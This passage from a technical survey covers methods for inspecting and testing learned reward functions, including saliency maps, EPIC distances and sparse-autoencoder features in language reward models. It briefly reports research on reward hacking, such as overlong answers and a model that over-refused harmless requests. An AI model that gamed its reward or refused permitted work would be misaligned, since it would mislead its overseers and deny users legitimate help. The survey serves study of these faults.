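*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that when an expert is right at the limit of a known constraint, the demonstrations leave more of the reward undetermined than usual. For instance, a driver who always travels at exactly the speed limit might like speed a little or a great deal, so we can't tell from recordings of their driving how fast they would go on a road without a limit.

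We can tell whether an option is forbidden only by observing the expert in a situation where it would be useful. If the path through the park floods and the lawn is off limits, the outside route becomes the best way across. If the walker takes it, we learn that it was allowed all along, but if the walker goes home instead, there is probably a rule against it that the first ten walks could not reveal.

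## Inspecting rewards stored in neural networks

A reward stored in a neural network is harder to read than a formula or a decision tree, because the network consists of weights, often millions of them, and looking at the weights won't show anyone whether it rewards theft. To inspect such a reward, people have to experiment on it by changing its inputs, looking for a simpler version of it or measuring what happens inside it. These experiments test the third premise of the argument for inspection, that a person who inspects a reward can tell what behaviour it will produce.

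### Three ways to probe a network

Michaud and colleagues tried three techniques that researchers had developed for other kinds of neural network.

Gradient saliency measures how sensitive the reward is to each input. For every pixel $x_i$ in an image, a program calculates $|\partial R/\partial x_i|$, the rate at which the reward changes as the pixel changes. It then draws a heat map that is brightest where a small change would affect the reward most. Because the map covers only small changes, it can miss inputs that matter. Suppose a reward is −10 when the car ahead is less than 5 metres away and 0 otherwise. At 20 metres or 3 metres, changing the gap slightly doesn't change the reward, so the map is blank even though the reward depends only on the gap.

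Occlusion maps test larger changes to the image than gradients do. The program blurs one region at a time and records how much the reward changes. Blurring removes information about exactly where an object is, so the map shows which regions contain objects whose position affects the reward. This works better than gradients for detailed images, where the important objects cover many pixels.

The third technique is to make up a situation, even one that could never occur, feed it to the network and see what reward comes out. Michaud and colleagues recommend using the maps to form a guess about what the network rewards, then testing the guess with made-up inputs. They also tried four more elaborate techniques, which worked poorly on the rewards they studied.

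The researchers recorded an expert agent and trained each network to predict the true reward for every move in the recordings, rather than to infer rewards from the demonstrations alone. This is much easier than IRL because the network is trained on the right answers, so the resulting rewards should be more accurate than any learned from behaviour alone. Faults in them therefore suggest that rewards learned by IRL may be faulty too, but are only indirect evidence about which faults IRL produces.

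### A wrong rule that did no harm

In the first experiment, an agent moves around an 11-by-11 grid with a goal in either the top left or the bottom right corner. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The network receives an image from before each move and one from after. It should need both, because the agent hides the goal when standing on it, so only the first image shows where the goal was.

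The saliency map showed that the network mostly ignored the first image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a different rule, which gives 1 if no goal is visible after the move and 0 if one is. They tested this with made-up images:

| What the image after the move shows | Correct reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one of them | 1 | About 0 |
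| Many goals | 1 | A negative number |

The last row suggests a slightly different rule from the one they guessed, in which the reward is lower the more goals are visible. In the recordings, the goal disappears exactly when the agent steps onto it, so this rule and the true one agree on every move. The network learned the wrong rule even though it had the correct reward for each of those moves.

An agent trained on the faulty reward did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a new grid with goals in both corners, where the network's outputs were plainly wrong. The network gave about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else. But reaching a goal still earned more than any other move, and an agent responds to differences between rewards. Lowering every reward by the same amount has no effect if the agent can't change how long an episode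 lasts. If reaching the goal ends the episode, a small penalty for each earlier step only encourages the agent to get there sooner.

Someone who studied the saliency map would have correctly concluded that the rule was wrong, but would probably have mispredicted what the agent would do. Finding the flaw is still useful because it shows where the reward would fail. Michaud and colleagues imagine a grid with an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it. An agent with this reward would head for that object and never reach a goal. No one could have learned this by watching the agent in the two grids, where it behaved perfectly.

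### A reward that depends on the score display

Michaud and colleagues then studied two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, in which the true reward is 1 whenever the player scores. In Breakout, the occlusion map was brightest around the ball, which makes sense because the player scores when the ball hits a brick. In Seaquest, it was brightest around the score display at the top of the screen. The Seaquest display changes at the same time as the reward, so the network could detect a point from the change in digits. Breakout updates its display one step too late for this to work.

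When they removed the display, the Breakout reward gave the same outputs as before and the Seaquest reward became very noisy, as the maps suggested. They also trained agents with and without the display and measured how many points each scored. All the learned rewards came from recordings that included the display.

| Game | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
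|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, with display | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, without display | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, with display | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, without display | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The maps suggested that losing the display would harm the Seaquest agent's performance the most. Its score did fall, but the score of the agent trained on the true reward fell by more, so the agent with the damaged reward did better than before relative to that agent. Michaud and colleagues give no error ranges, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Even so, the maps were a good guide to the reward's outputs but not to the agent's performance.

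Their explanation is that saliency and occlusion treat all changes in the output as equally important. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the outputs enormously but leaves the best policy the same. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states might change the outputs only slightly but send the agent somewhere else. Potential shaping causes the same problem. If a reward contains the term $\gamma\Phi(s')$, then its gradient contains $\gamma\,\partial\Phi/\partial s'$, and the map highlights the parts of the image that $\Phi$ is sensitive to, although $\Phi$ has no effect on which policies are best.

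### Searching for a simpler equivalent

One remedy is to remove the shaping before looking at the reward. Jenner and Gleave, in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search through all the rewards that differ from the learned one only by potential shaping, and pick the one that should be easiest to understand:

$$\min_\theta \; J(r_\theta), \qquad r_\theta = r + F_\theta.$$

Here $r$ is the learned reward, $F_\theta$ is the shaping term for a potential with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $J$ is a cost that is low for rewards that are easy to read. Jenner and Gleave tried two costs:

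$$J_{\text{sparse}} = E\big[f(r_\theta(s,a,s'))\big], \qquad J_{\text{smooth}} = E\big[f(r_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) - r_\theta(s_{t+1},a_{t+1},s_{t+2}))\big],$$

where $f(x)$ is either $|x|$ or $\log(1+|x|)$. The sparse cost favours rewards that are close to zero almost everywhere, so that a reader has only a few moves to think about. The smooth cost favours rewards that change little from one step to the next, so that a reader can follow the trend. The program adjusts $\theta$ by gradient descent. It needs only to be able to query the learned reward, so the method works whatever kind of model the reward is and however someone learned it. Jenner and Gleave suggest running the search with several costs and showing people all the results.

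In the corridor example from the start, the shaped rewards were −6.8 for moving from A to B, 6.5 for turning back and 3 for leaving, with an average size of about 5.4. The original reward, 1 for leaving and 0 for the other two moves, has an average size of 0.33. But the search wouldn't return this reward, because the sparse cost is lowest when the original reward is shaped with potentials of 0.9 at A and 1 at B. The rewards are then 0 for moving from A to B, −0.19 for turning back and 0 for leaving, with an average size of 0.06. This version is easy to read and has the same best policy, but a reader would take it for a rule against turning back and wouldn't learn that the agent's goal is to reach the exit.

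This problem didn't arise in Jenner and Gleave's tests on a 10-by-10 grid, probably because such a potential would change the rewards of far more moves there. They took a simple reward for reaching a goal and disguised it with three kinds of shaping, one of them random. In each case, the search recovered something close to the original. It also recovered a reward for following a particular diagonal path, a harder case because that reward isn't sparse.

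Learned rewards were much harder to clean up. Jenner and Gleave trained rewards for the same grids from preference comparisons and, separately, from demonstrations with AIRL, the adversarial method that splits its output into a reward and a shaping term. The search made the goal somewhat easier to see in the rewards learned from comparisons, but those rewards still looked noisy. The AIRL rewards differed even more from the true ones, and the search couldn't remove the difference.

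The search had worked well on artificial shaping, so it is probably not the problem. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the learned rewards were not just complicated versions of the right one. They found something similar in mountain car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The search made rewards learned from comparisons much simpler in that task, but they believe the remaining noise reflects real errors.

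For AIRL, another possible explanation is that the demonstrations left much of the reward undetermined. An expert who goes straight to the goal demonstrates little about the reward on squares far from the path, so a learned reward can look like noise on most of the map and still lead an agent to the goal from the usual starting square. Whether this is an error depends on whether the agent will ever visit those squares.

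Jenner and Gleave mention that searching a larger set of equivalent rewards might remove more of the noise. For example, the search could allow any change that preserves the best policy in one known environment. But the simplified reward could then have a different best policy from the original if the environment changed.

Shaping can also make the best policy easier or harder for a learning algorithm to find, even though it doesn't change which policy is best. In the corridor, an agent in training might get stuck collecting 6.5 for turning back, while a person looking at the simplified reward would expect it to leave. The simplified reward shows what a perfect learner would do, but real learners may fall short in ways that depend on the version of the reward they trained on.

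### Fitting a simple model to a complex one

Another approach is to train a simple model to imitate the complex reward and then read the simple model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes such surrogate models, which may be decision trees, lists of rules or weighted sums of a few features. The reader can reason about the surrogate directly, without querying the original.

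Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos applied this idea to rewards in *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes* (2019). As Michaud and colleagues describe it, their method fits a decision tree to the whole reward and ranks the features by how much they contribute to the tree's predictions. It then ranks the features again using LIME, which fits a simple model to the reward's behaviour around a single state. Russell and Santos argue that people can trust the two rankings as an explanation of the reward if they largely agree.

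Michaud and colleagues object that the original reward may have faults that the simplified model doesn't capture. For example, suppose a reward gives 0 in half of all states and 1 in the other half, except that one state in 10,000 gives 5 when it should give 0. A tree that returns 0 for that state and matches the reward everywhere else accounts for 99% of the variance in the reward, which is an excellent fit by the usual standards. But the tree doesn't reveal the error, and an agent that trains on the original reward will look for the state that gives 5. Training searches for the highest rewards, so it tends to find rare errors that barely affect an average.

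*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) describes a related problem with surrogates for networks that predict numbers. A surrogate could match the network's outputs closely and still miss whatever made the network better than a simple model. Some closely matching surrogates predicted the data worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Eshbaugh didn't study rewards, but the result suggests that how closely a surrogate matches a network is a poor measure of how much of the network's important structure it captures.

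Some surrogates are exact. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites a method that turns a large collection of decision trees into one tree with identical outputs. For a neural reward, a simpler way to remove the gap between the surrogate and the original is to train the agent on the surrogate, so that the reader inspects the same reward the agent uses. The agent performs somewhat worse if the surrogate is too simple, as happened with the readable trees for Atari games.

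### Two trajectories and their rewards

People often explain a judgment by comparing what happened with what might have happened. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) explain learned rewards in the same way. They show a short stretch of an agent's behaviour next to an alternative that starts in the same state, with the average reward for each. For example, if a car gets an average reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the other lane, a person might guess that the reward function discourages swerving.

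Most such pairs would teach a person very little, so Wehner and colleagues took six criteria for a good comparison from earlier research on explanation. A program scores every pair on each criterion and adds up the scores with weights. The weights below are the best of 30 random sets that they tried:

| Criterion | What the program prefers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference between the two rewards | 0.98 |
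| Proximity | Trajectories that are similar to each other | 0.98 |
| Diversity | Pairs that differ from those already shown | 0.58 |
| State importance | A starting state where the agent strongly favours some actions | 0.53 |
| Realisticness | An alternative that earns more than the original | 0.30 |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories | 0.85 |

Wehner and colleagues define "realisticness" oddly because they want alternatives that an agent trained on this reward might produce, and such an agent would tend to get a lot of reward.

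To find good pairs, they adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to choose moves. The program takes a state from the original trajectory and builds a tree of possible continuations:

1. Pick a branch of the tree that has untried actions, favouring branches that have scored well or that it has rarely visited.
2. Add one of the untried actions.
3. Continue with random actions until the trajectory ends, and score the resulting pair on the six criteria.
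4. Use that score to update the estimates for all the earlier steps on the branch.

After ten rounds, the program commits to the action with the best estimate and repeats the process from the next state. It does this for every possible starting state in the original trajectory and keeps the pair with the highest score.

Wehner and colleagues tested the method on a reward that AIRL had learned from 1,000 expert trajectories, so the experiment directly concerns IRL. The agent moves through a burning building on a grid and must rescue seven people and reduce the fire. Wehner and colleagues used small neural networks instead of human readers. They trained each network on 800 pairs of trajectories, described by 46 features such as the average distance from an object, to predict the average reward of a trajectory and the difference in reward within a pair. They then measured the correlation between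 each network's predictions and the actual rewards for new pairs.

The networks that learned from the tree search did best, and those that learned from randomly generated pairs did much worse. But the correlation was never above 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% (0.60 squared) of the variation in the rewards. Wehner and colleagues suggest that 800 pairs may have been too few, that the 46 features may have left out something important, or that the pairs may not have covered enough of the environment. They also describe the reward as noisy, with different values for situations that look much the same, which fits what Jenner and Gleave found with AIRL.

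Of the six criteria, a large difference in reward was most closely associated with better predictions. This might not hold for people. They can follow only a few features at once, while a network can compare dozens, so short and simple pairs probably matter more to them.

The pairs from the tree search were under three steps long on average. Pairs this short can show that a reward favours picking up a fire extinguisher, but probably not how it scores a long rescue. Shaping can also distort the comparison, because the two trajectories in a pair start in the same state but usually end in different ones. With no discounting, if two three-step trajectories end in states with potentials of 5 and −2, shaping alone makes their average rewards differ by 7/3, or about 2.3. A person would look for the reason in the agent's actions and might easily invent one. Pairs of equal length that diverge and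 then end in the same state would avoid this problem.

The method also requires an agent already trained on the reward, because that agent generates the original trajectories. AIRL trains such an agent anyway, but with other learning methods, nobody can use the pairs to check a reward before training an agent on it.

### Reading features inside language reward models

Recent work on neural rewards has concentrated on language models. Companies often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores answers and that has itself learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. The last step in a typical reward model is simple:

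$$r = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is a list of several thousand internal activations and $w$ and $b$ are learned. The individual activations rarely mean anything to a person. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites $h$ as a combination of a few features from a very long list, in the hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable idea.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the autoencoder into the reward model, so that the score is a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features. To find out what a feature means, they collect passages that activate it and ask GPT-4o, a language model, to describe what the passages have in common. One feature, which has a positive weight, responds to calculations and programming. Another responds to ethical considerations. They also adjusted the weights of some safety-related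 features, which changed the scores a lot on the data they were targeting and very little elsewhere.

This resembles the weighted features of older IRL methods, but on a far larger scale. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the autoencoder has 65,536 features, and up to 192 of them can be active for a single answer. The descriptions are also loose enough to fit more than one behavior. A positive weight on "calculations and programming" might mean that the model rewards correct technical work, or that it rewards anything that looks technical, which would be a serious fault.

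*SAFER* (2025) uses similar features to look for one subject, safety. The method finds the features whose activity differs most between the answers people chose and the ones they rejected, then has GPT-4o rate how relevant each feature is to safety. The researchers tested the selected features by using them to corrupt or clean up the training data.

However, a component's contribution to the final sum doesn't always show how much it causally affects the score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared two ways of measuring the importance of each of the 64 main components in a reward model. The first measures the component's contribution to the final sum. The second is a causal test that replaces the component's activity on a preferred answer with its activity on a rejected answer, runs the rest of the model and measures how much the score changes. The correlation between the two rankings,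 which would be 1 if they matched, averaged −0.256 in one reward model and −0.027 in the other.

In one example, the component with the largest contribution was in the last layer, and swapping its activity had almost no effect. The component with the largest causal effect was in the first layer, which contributes little to the sum directly but affects everything after it. Nadaf ran this comparison on only one pair of answers per category, or three pairs per model, so the exact correlations are uncertain. But a difference this large is a good reason to distrust any explanation based on contributions alone.

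Zhang and colleagues' design partly avoids this problem because its features feed directly into the final sum. Switching off a single feature therefore changes the score by exactly that feature's contribution. It is still uncertain which property of the text activates the feature, since identifying that property depends on GPT-4o's description.

### Checking explanations written in words

An explanation in ordinary language is easier to understand than a list of features, and researchers can test it by rewriting the answer. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) describes a method that rewrites answers to vary qualities from a fixed list, then checks how the reward model's preference changes. The method is not guaranteed to find a rewrite that reverses the preference.

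He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, replace the fixed list with a language model trained to compare two answers and state what the higher-scoring one does that the reward model might score highly. They check each explanation in two ways. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's score. They then train the explainer further to make it more likely to give explanations that pass both checks.

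GPT-4o's explanations passed both checks 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model, while those from the trained explainers passed 38% to 48% of the time. Even the best explainer therefore failed at least one check more than half the time. Some of those failures may come from the rewriting, since it is hard to remove one quality from an answer without changing others. But all the explanations were plausible enough for a language model to propose, so a reader who relied on plausibility would accept many that are wrong.

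The checks also show only that a behaviour affects the score, not what a language model would do after training on that reward. That depends on how easily the model can produce the behaviour and on what else earns a high score.

### Features in a reward inferred from behaviour

All of these language reward models learned from people's preferences. The closest work on a reward inferred from behaviour is by Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, who treat a finished language model as the expert. They collect answers from the model and from an earlier version of it, before it trained on human feedback. They then train a new network to pick out the finished model's answer from a group that also contains four answers from the earlier version. In theory, this gives the reward

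$$R(x,\tau) = \log\frac{\pi_E(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_0(\tau \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $\pi_E$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the finished and earlier models give to answer $\tau$ for prompt $x$, and $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to that prompt. If feedback made one answer three times as likely and left another unchanged, the first gets a reward higher by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

Beigi and colleagues tested this in cases where they knew the reward used to train the model. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89 across five reward models. When they trained the earlier version of the model on the inferred reward, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original expert's nearly half the time (46% to 49%).

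They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the inferred reward into features. To find the features responsible for reward hacking, they compared each feature's average contribution on known examples of hacking with its usual contribution. The program flags any feature that is more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution. For example, if a feature normally adds 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and adds 1.1 on the hacked examples, it is flagged because it is three standard deviations above normal.

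For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, the program flagged 22 features. Based on GPT-4o's descriptions, they fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. Beigi and colleagues then tested whether the flagged features caused the models' behaviour. In a model that refused too many harmless requests, training with a penalty on such features cut those refusals from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is better evidence for the third premise than a saliency map provides, because the researchers used what they read in the reward to predict how a change would affect the model, and the prediction was correct.

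Beigi and colleagues needed about 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking, so someone has to know what the fault looks like before the program can find the features behind it. The formula also limits what a reader can learn because, like the rewards that fit a single environment, this reward restates the expert's policy, in this case compared with an earlier version. The features describe how feedback changed the model on the prompts Beigi and colleagues used, so its behaviour on very different prompts remains an open question.

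Using the same method on human demonstrations would raise another difficulty, because it needs a record of how the expert behaved before acquiring the goal. Developers can keep the earlier version of a language model, but there is no saved earlier version of a doctor or a taxi driver, so a researcher would have to compare the expert with something else, such as a novice or an agent that acts at random. The result would depend on that choice. A taxi driver's most prominent feature would probably be staying on the road when compared with a random agent, but it might be knowing which bridge to avoid at rush hour when compared with a novice.

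## How inspection is tested

An experiment can test whether a learned reward is right, whether an explanation describes it correctly, or whether a person can predict an agent's behaviour from that explanation. These are separate questions, and few experiments answer more than one. For example, He, Wu and colleagues rewrote answers to test whether their explainer's sentences were true of the reward model. No readers took part, and the test did not assess whether the reward was one that people wanted.

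### Distance from a known reward

In an experiment, researchers can generate demonstrations from a reward of their own and then compare the learned reward with it. Comparing the numbers directly is no use, because scaling and potential shaping can change every number without affecting the best policies. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores both kinds of change, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). The calculation starts by putting each reward into a standard form:

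$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn at random. The average of $R(s,A,S')$ is the typical reward for leaving $s$. If shaping raises the potential of $s$, every reward for leaving $s$ falls by the same amount, including the typical one, so subtracting the typical reward cancels the change. The term with $s'$ does the same for the state the agent arrives in, and the last term removes any constant.

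In the two-square corridor from the start, shaping made turning back look better than leaving. The standard form undoes this:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | −6.8 | −0.23 |
| B back to A | 0 | 6.5 | −0.23 |
| B to the exit | 1 | 3 | 0.47 |

(These figures give all three places equal weight and assume that an impossible jump from A to the exit would also have earned 1 before shaping.)

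The program then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of moves, and converts it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Two rewards that differ only by shaping and scale have a distance of 0, unrelated rewards about 0.71 and exact opposites 1.

Gleave and colleagues tried this in a simulated maze where an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in several ways, trained new agents on them, and scored those agents with the true reward, both in the same maze and after moving the wall. They measured the distances here on the moves of an agent that acted at random:

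| Reward | EPIC distance from the truth | Score, same maze | Score, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to the true values | 0.036 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distance correctly predicted which rewards would fail in both mazes. Watching the agents that AIRL trains alongside its rewards could easily have given the wrong answer. In the original maze, those agents scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but new agents trained from scratch on the same rewards did very badly.

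Watching an agent also misses errors that don't yet affect its behavior, as it would with the agent from the guarded shop that steals once the cameras break. EPIC has a similar limitation, because it compares rewards only on the moves included in the calculation. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function named Mirage that matches the true one except that it gives a higher reward near a spot agents rarely visit. On a random agent's moves, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017, smaller than for any of the learned rewards, yet an agent trained on it scored −30.4. Adding an expert's moves, which helped the data cover that spot, raised the distance to 0.397.

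Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by training on the learned reward $\hat R$ instead of the true reward $R$:

$$G_R(\pi_R) - G_R(\pi_{\hat R}) \;\le\; \frac{16K\,\|R\|}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R).$$

Here $G_R$ is the expected return under the true reward, $\|R\|$ is the typical size of a reward, and $K$ is 1 or more, depending on how well the chosen moves cover what the agents do. The limit is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no agent can lose more than 200. Even with $K = 1$, the limit reaches 200 at a distance of 0.125, so it guarantees nothing at larger distances.

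### A distance for one environment

EPIC separates rewards that could lead to different behaviour in some environment, even if they lead to the same behaviour in the current one. For example, the shopper who fears the fine and the shopper who objects to theft both pay when the chance of getting caught, $p$, is 0.4, but the EPIC distance between their rewards is above zero. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that depend on the environment. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in that environment. The STARC distance between the two shoppers' rewards is therefore zero when $p$ is 0.4, but not when $p$ is 0.1.

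These distances also begin with a standard form, such as

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = E_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $V^\pi$ is the expected return of some fixed policy under $R$, for instance acting at random, and $S'$ is a next state drawn with the environment's own probabilities. Averaging over $S'$ removes any reward that has merely moved between the possible outcomes of an action, which EPIC leaves in. The program then divides each standard form by its overall size and measures how far apart they are.

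Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance bounds the worst possible loss from above and below. If the distance is small, using the wrong reward to choose between any two policies loses little return, relative to the gap between the best and worst returns available, and if it is large, at least one such choice loses a lot. EPIC has no such guarantee. In a test with 49,152 pairs of random rewards, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.778 for EPIC, and 0.782 for the measure from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). That paper objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on moves unlike those in their training data, where their outputs are inaccurate.

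In larger environments, researchers have to estimate the distance between rewards from samples, and the estimates can be poor. Skalse and colleagues compared four rewards with the true one in a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target. A shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate for the true reward with its sign reversed was 1.71. The four were in the right order, but nobody could have known from the 0.90 alone that the shaped copy was equivalent to the true reward. In robotics, Wilde and Alonso-Mora show that two classes of measure, which cover most of those in use, can fail to indicate how good a robot's learned behaviour is.

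All of these distances require the true reward or a good substitute for it, and a hospital that learns a reward from its doctors has neither. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning rewards by several methods and looking for clusters, because a result that many methods produce is more likely to be correct. This would help with errors peculiar to one algorithm but not with errors in the demonstrations, since several methods could learn from the thief's recordings and all produce rewards that favor stealing. They also suggest inspecting one reward in a cluster and using the distances to extend the conclusion to the others. For example, a person could read a reward program and then measure how far a neural reward is from it.

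### Using a person's rankings

A person who can't write down the true reward may still know which of two outcomes is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such judgments to score a reward. Their trajectory alignment coefficient compares pairs of trajectories, or pairs of gambles between trajectories. If $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders, and there are no ties, the coefficient is

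$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q},$$

which runs from −1 to 1.

In one of their examples, a safe car journey has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one journey in ten then averages 4, so this reward ranks it above a parked car. Most people would rather leave the car parked. If they agree with the reward about the other five pairs, the coefficient is 4/6, or 0.67. The crash penalty would have to exceed 90 for the reward to favour staying parked, but someone who only read the numbers might well approve of a penalty of 50, since it is five times the return from a safe journey.

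Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people who work with reinforcement learning to choose between reward functions for a small simulated world. Participants were 41% more successful at picking rewards that trained good agents when they had the coefficient than when they had only the reward functions. They also reported a lower workload with the coefficient, and 82% preferred having it. The study was small and concerned reward design, not IRL. Still, it is direct evidence against relying on the third premise, because the participants had relevant training and still chose worse when they had only the reward functions to read.

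The coefficient also takes effort to use. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports that the coefficient helped people write rewards for a simulated Moon landing, but they revised their designs 40 times. Like EPIC, the coefficient can reveal a problem only in the cases somebody thought to include.

### What people learn from an explanation

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues for explaining a robot's reward to people because they can teach the robot more efficiently if they understand where it has misjudged their goals. To test whether an explanation works, researchers need to measure that understanding. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) proposed four measures of how well a person's reward matches an agent's and tried them on volunteers. A statistical analysis of the results found two components,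 one for the similarity of features and weights and the other for the similarity of policies.

The match between policies matters more for the third premise. A reader could memorise the shop's payoffs perfectly and still not know whether the agent will steal. This reader would count as a success in a study that only measures whether people remember the weights.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many ways of explaining rewards with different numbers of features. Telling people about the reward directly was effective regardless of the number of features, but people understood rewards with more features less well and found the task more demanding. Giving people all or nearly all of the information was also associated with a higher workload. Abstraction, which describes the reward in broader terms, was the most effective of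 the less direct approaches and was associated with a lower workload for complex rewards.

If a reward has only a few named features, printing the weights is probably best. That won't work for a language reward model with 65,536 features, so people will have to rely on some kind of summary. Sanneman found that an abstraction needs to suit the domain and the user. It also has to show whatever is wrong with the reward. If a summary of the braking reward says that it "encourages careful driving", it leaves out the dashboard light, and readers can't detect the problem from the summary.

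Another approach is to show people what the agent does and ask them to infer its goal. They are then in effect doing IRL themselves, and they face the same ambiguity as an algorithm.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, compared showing people what a robot had learned with telling them what it was uncertain about. Twelve people taught a robot arm to carry a mug across a table. They knew all four goals: to keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from a laptop and away from people. The first demonstrations the robot received had left one goal unclear. The robot then asked for three more in one of three ways: without any guidance, after acting out what it had learned so far, or after stating which feature it was uncertain about. Each participant tried all three ways.

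The researchers retrained the reward with each person's new demonstrations and scored how well it picked out good trajectories, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot had named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot had given no guidance, and by about as much (0.016) when the robot had acted out its current reward.

These differences are small, and some of the benefit may come from the retraining, which took a specific feature into account only when the robot had named one. The robot's statement was also correct every time, so the experiment shows that people can act on a correct diagnosis, not that they can make one. The people who watched the robot had to make their own diagnosis, and their corrections didn't improve the reward, even though they had just heard all four goals.

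### A driving test for agents

If people find it hard to predict an agent's behaviour from its reward, they could test the agent instead. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) studies how short such a test can be. The paper counts an agent as aligned with a person in a particular environment if the agent's policy is optimal under that person's reward.

Suppose that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features, with weights $w$ for the person and $w'$ for the agent, and that the agent always acts optimally for $w'$. Suppose too that in each state one action $a$ is best for the person. Let $\Phi(s,a)$ be the discounted feature totals from taking $a$ in state $s$ and following the person's best policy afterwards. The agent is aligned if

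$$w' \cdot \big(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\big) > 0 \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every other action } b.$$

Each inequality divides the space of possible weights along a flat boundary and keeps one side. An agent passes if its weights lie on the kept side of every boundary. Weights on a boundary fail, because otherwise an agent with weights of zero would pass every exam, even though it could do anything.

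In the shop, suppose the features are having the trinket, buying it, stealing it and getting caught. Suppose also that the visit is a single choice between buying, stealing and leaving empty-handed, and that the examiner is the customer who objects to theft, with weights (60, −30, −40, 0). Buying is best under these weights, so the exam has two questions. The first is whether the agent values buying above stealing, which requires $w'_{\text{buy}} - w'_{\text{steal}} - p\,w'_{\text{caught}} > 0$. The second is whether it values buying above leaving with nothing, which requires $w'_{\text{trinket}} + w'_{\text{buy}} > 0$.

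An agent that is deterred only by the fine has weights (60, −30, 0, −100). When $p$ is 0.4, the two sums are 10 and 30, so it passes. This is correct, because the agent will pay in the guarded shop. When $p$ is 0.1, the first sum is −20, so it fails. The examiner can run the exam without interpreting the weights or imagining what the agent will do, but must use the value of $p$ for the shop where the agent will act.

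Brown and colleagues prove that examiners can also verify alignment exactly by asking the agent for rewards in sample states, for the values of states and actions, or for preferences between trajectories. Asking only which action the agent would take isn't enough, since an agent that buys the trinket today might be indifferent between buying and stealing, and steal it tomorrow. But if examiners can design the environments, then under certain conditions they can verify the agent's alignment across an infinite family of environments by seeing its policy in just two.

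This approach assumes that the agent acts on the reward it reports, which is doubtful for a finished language model. The examiner's own reward must also be known, a requirement that also limits EPIC. For people who can't state their reward, Brown and colleagues propose estimating it from their preferences and generating the exam from the estimate, but any error in the estimate then carries over to the exam.

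### Correcting a reward through its explanations

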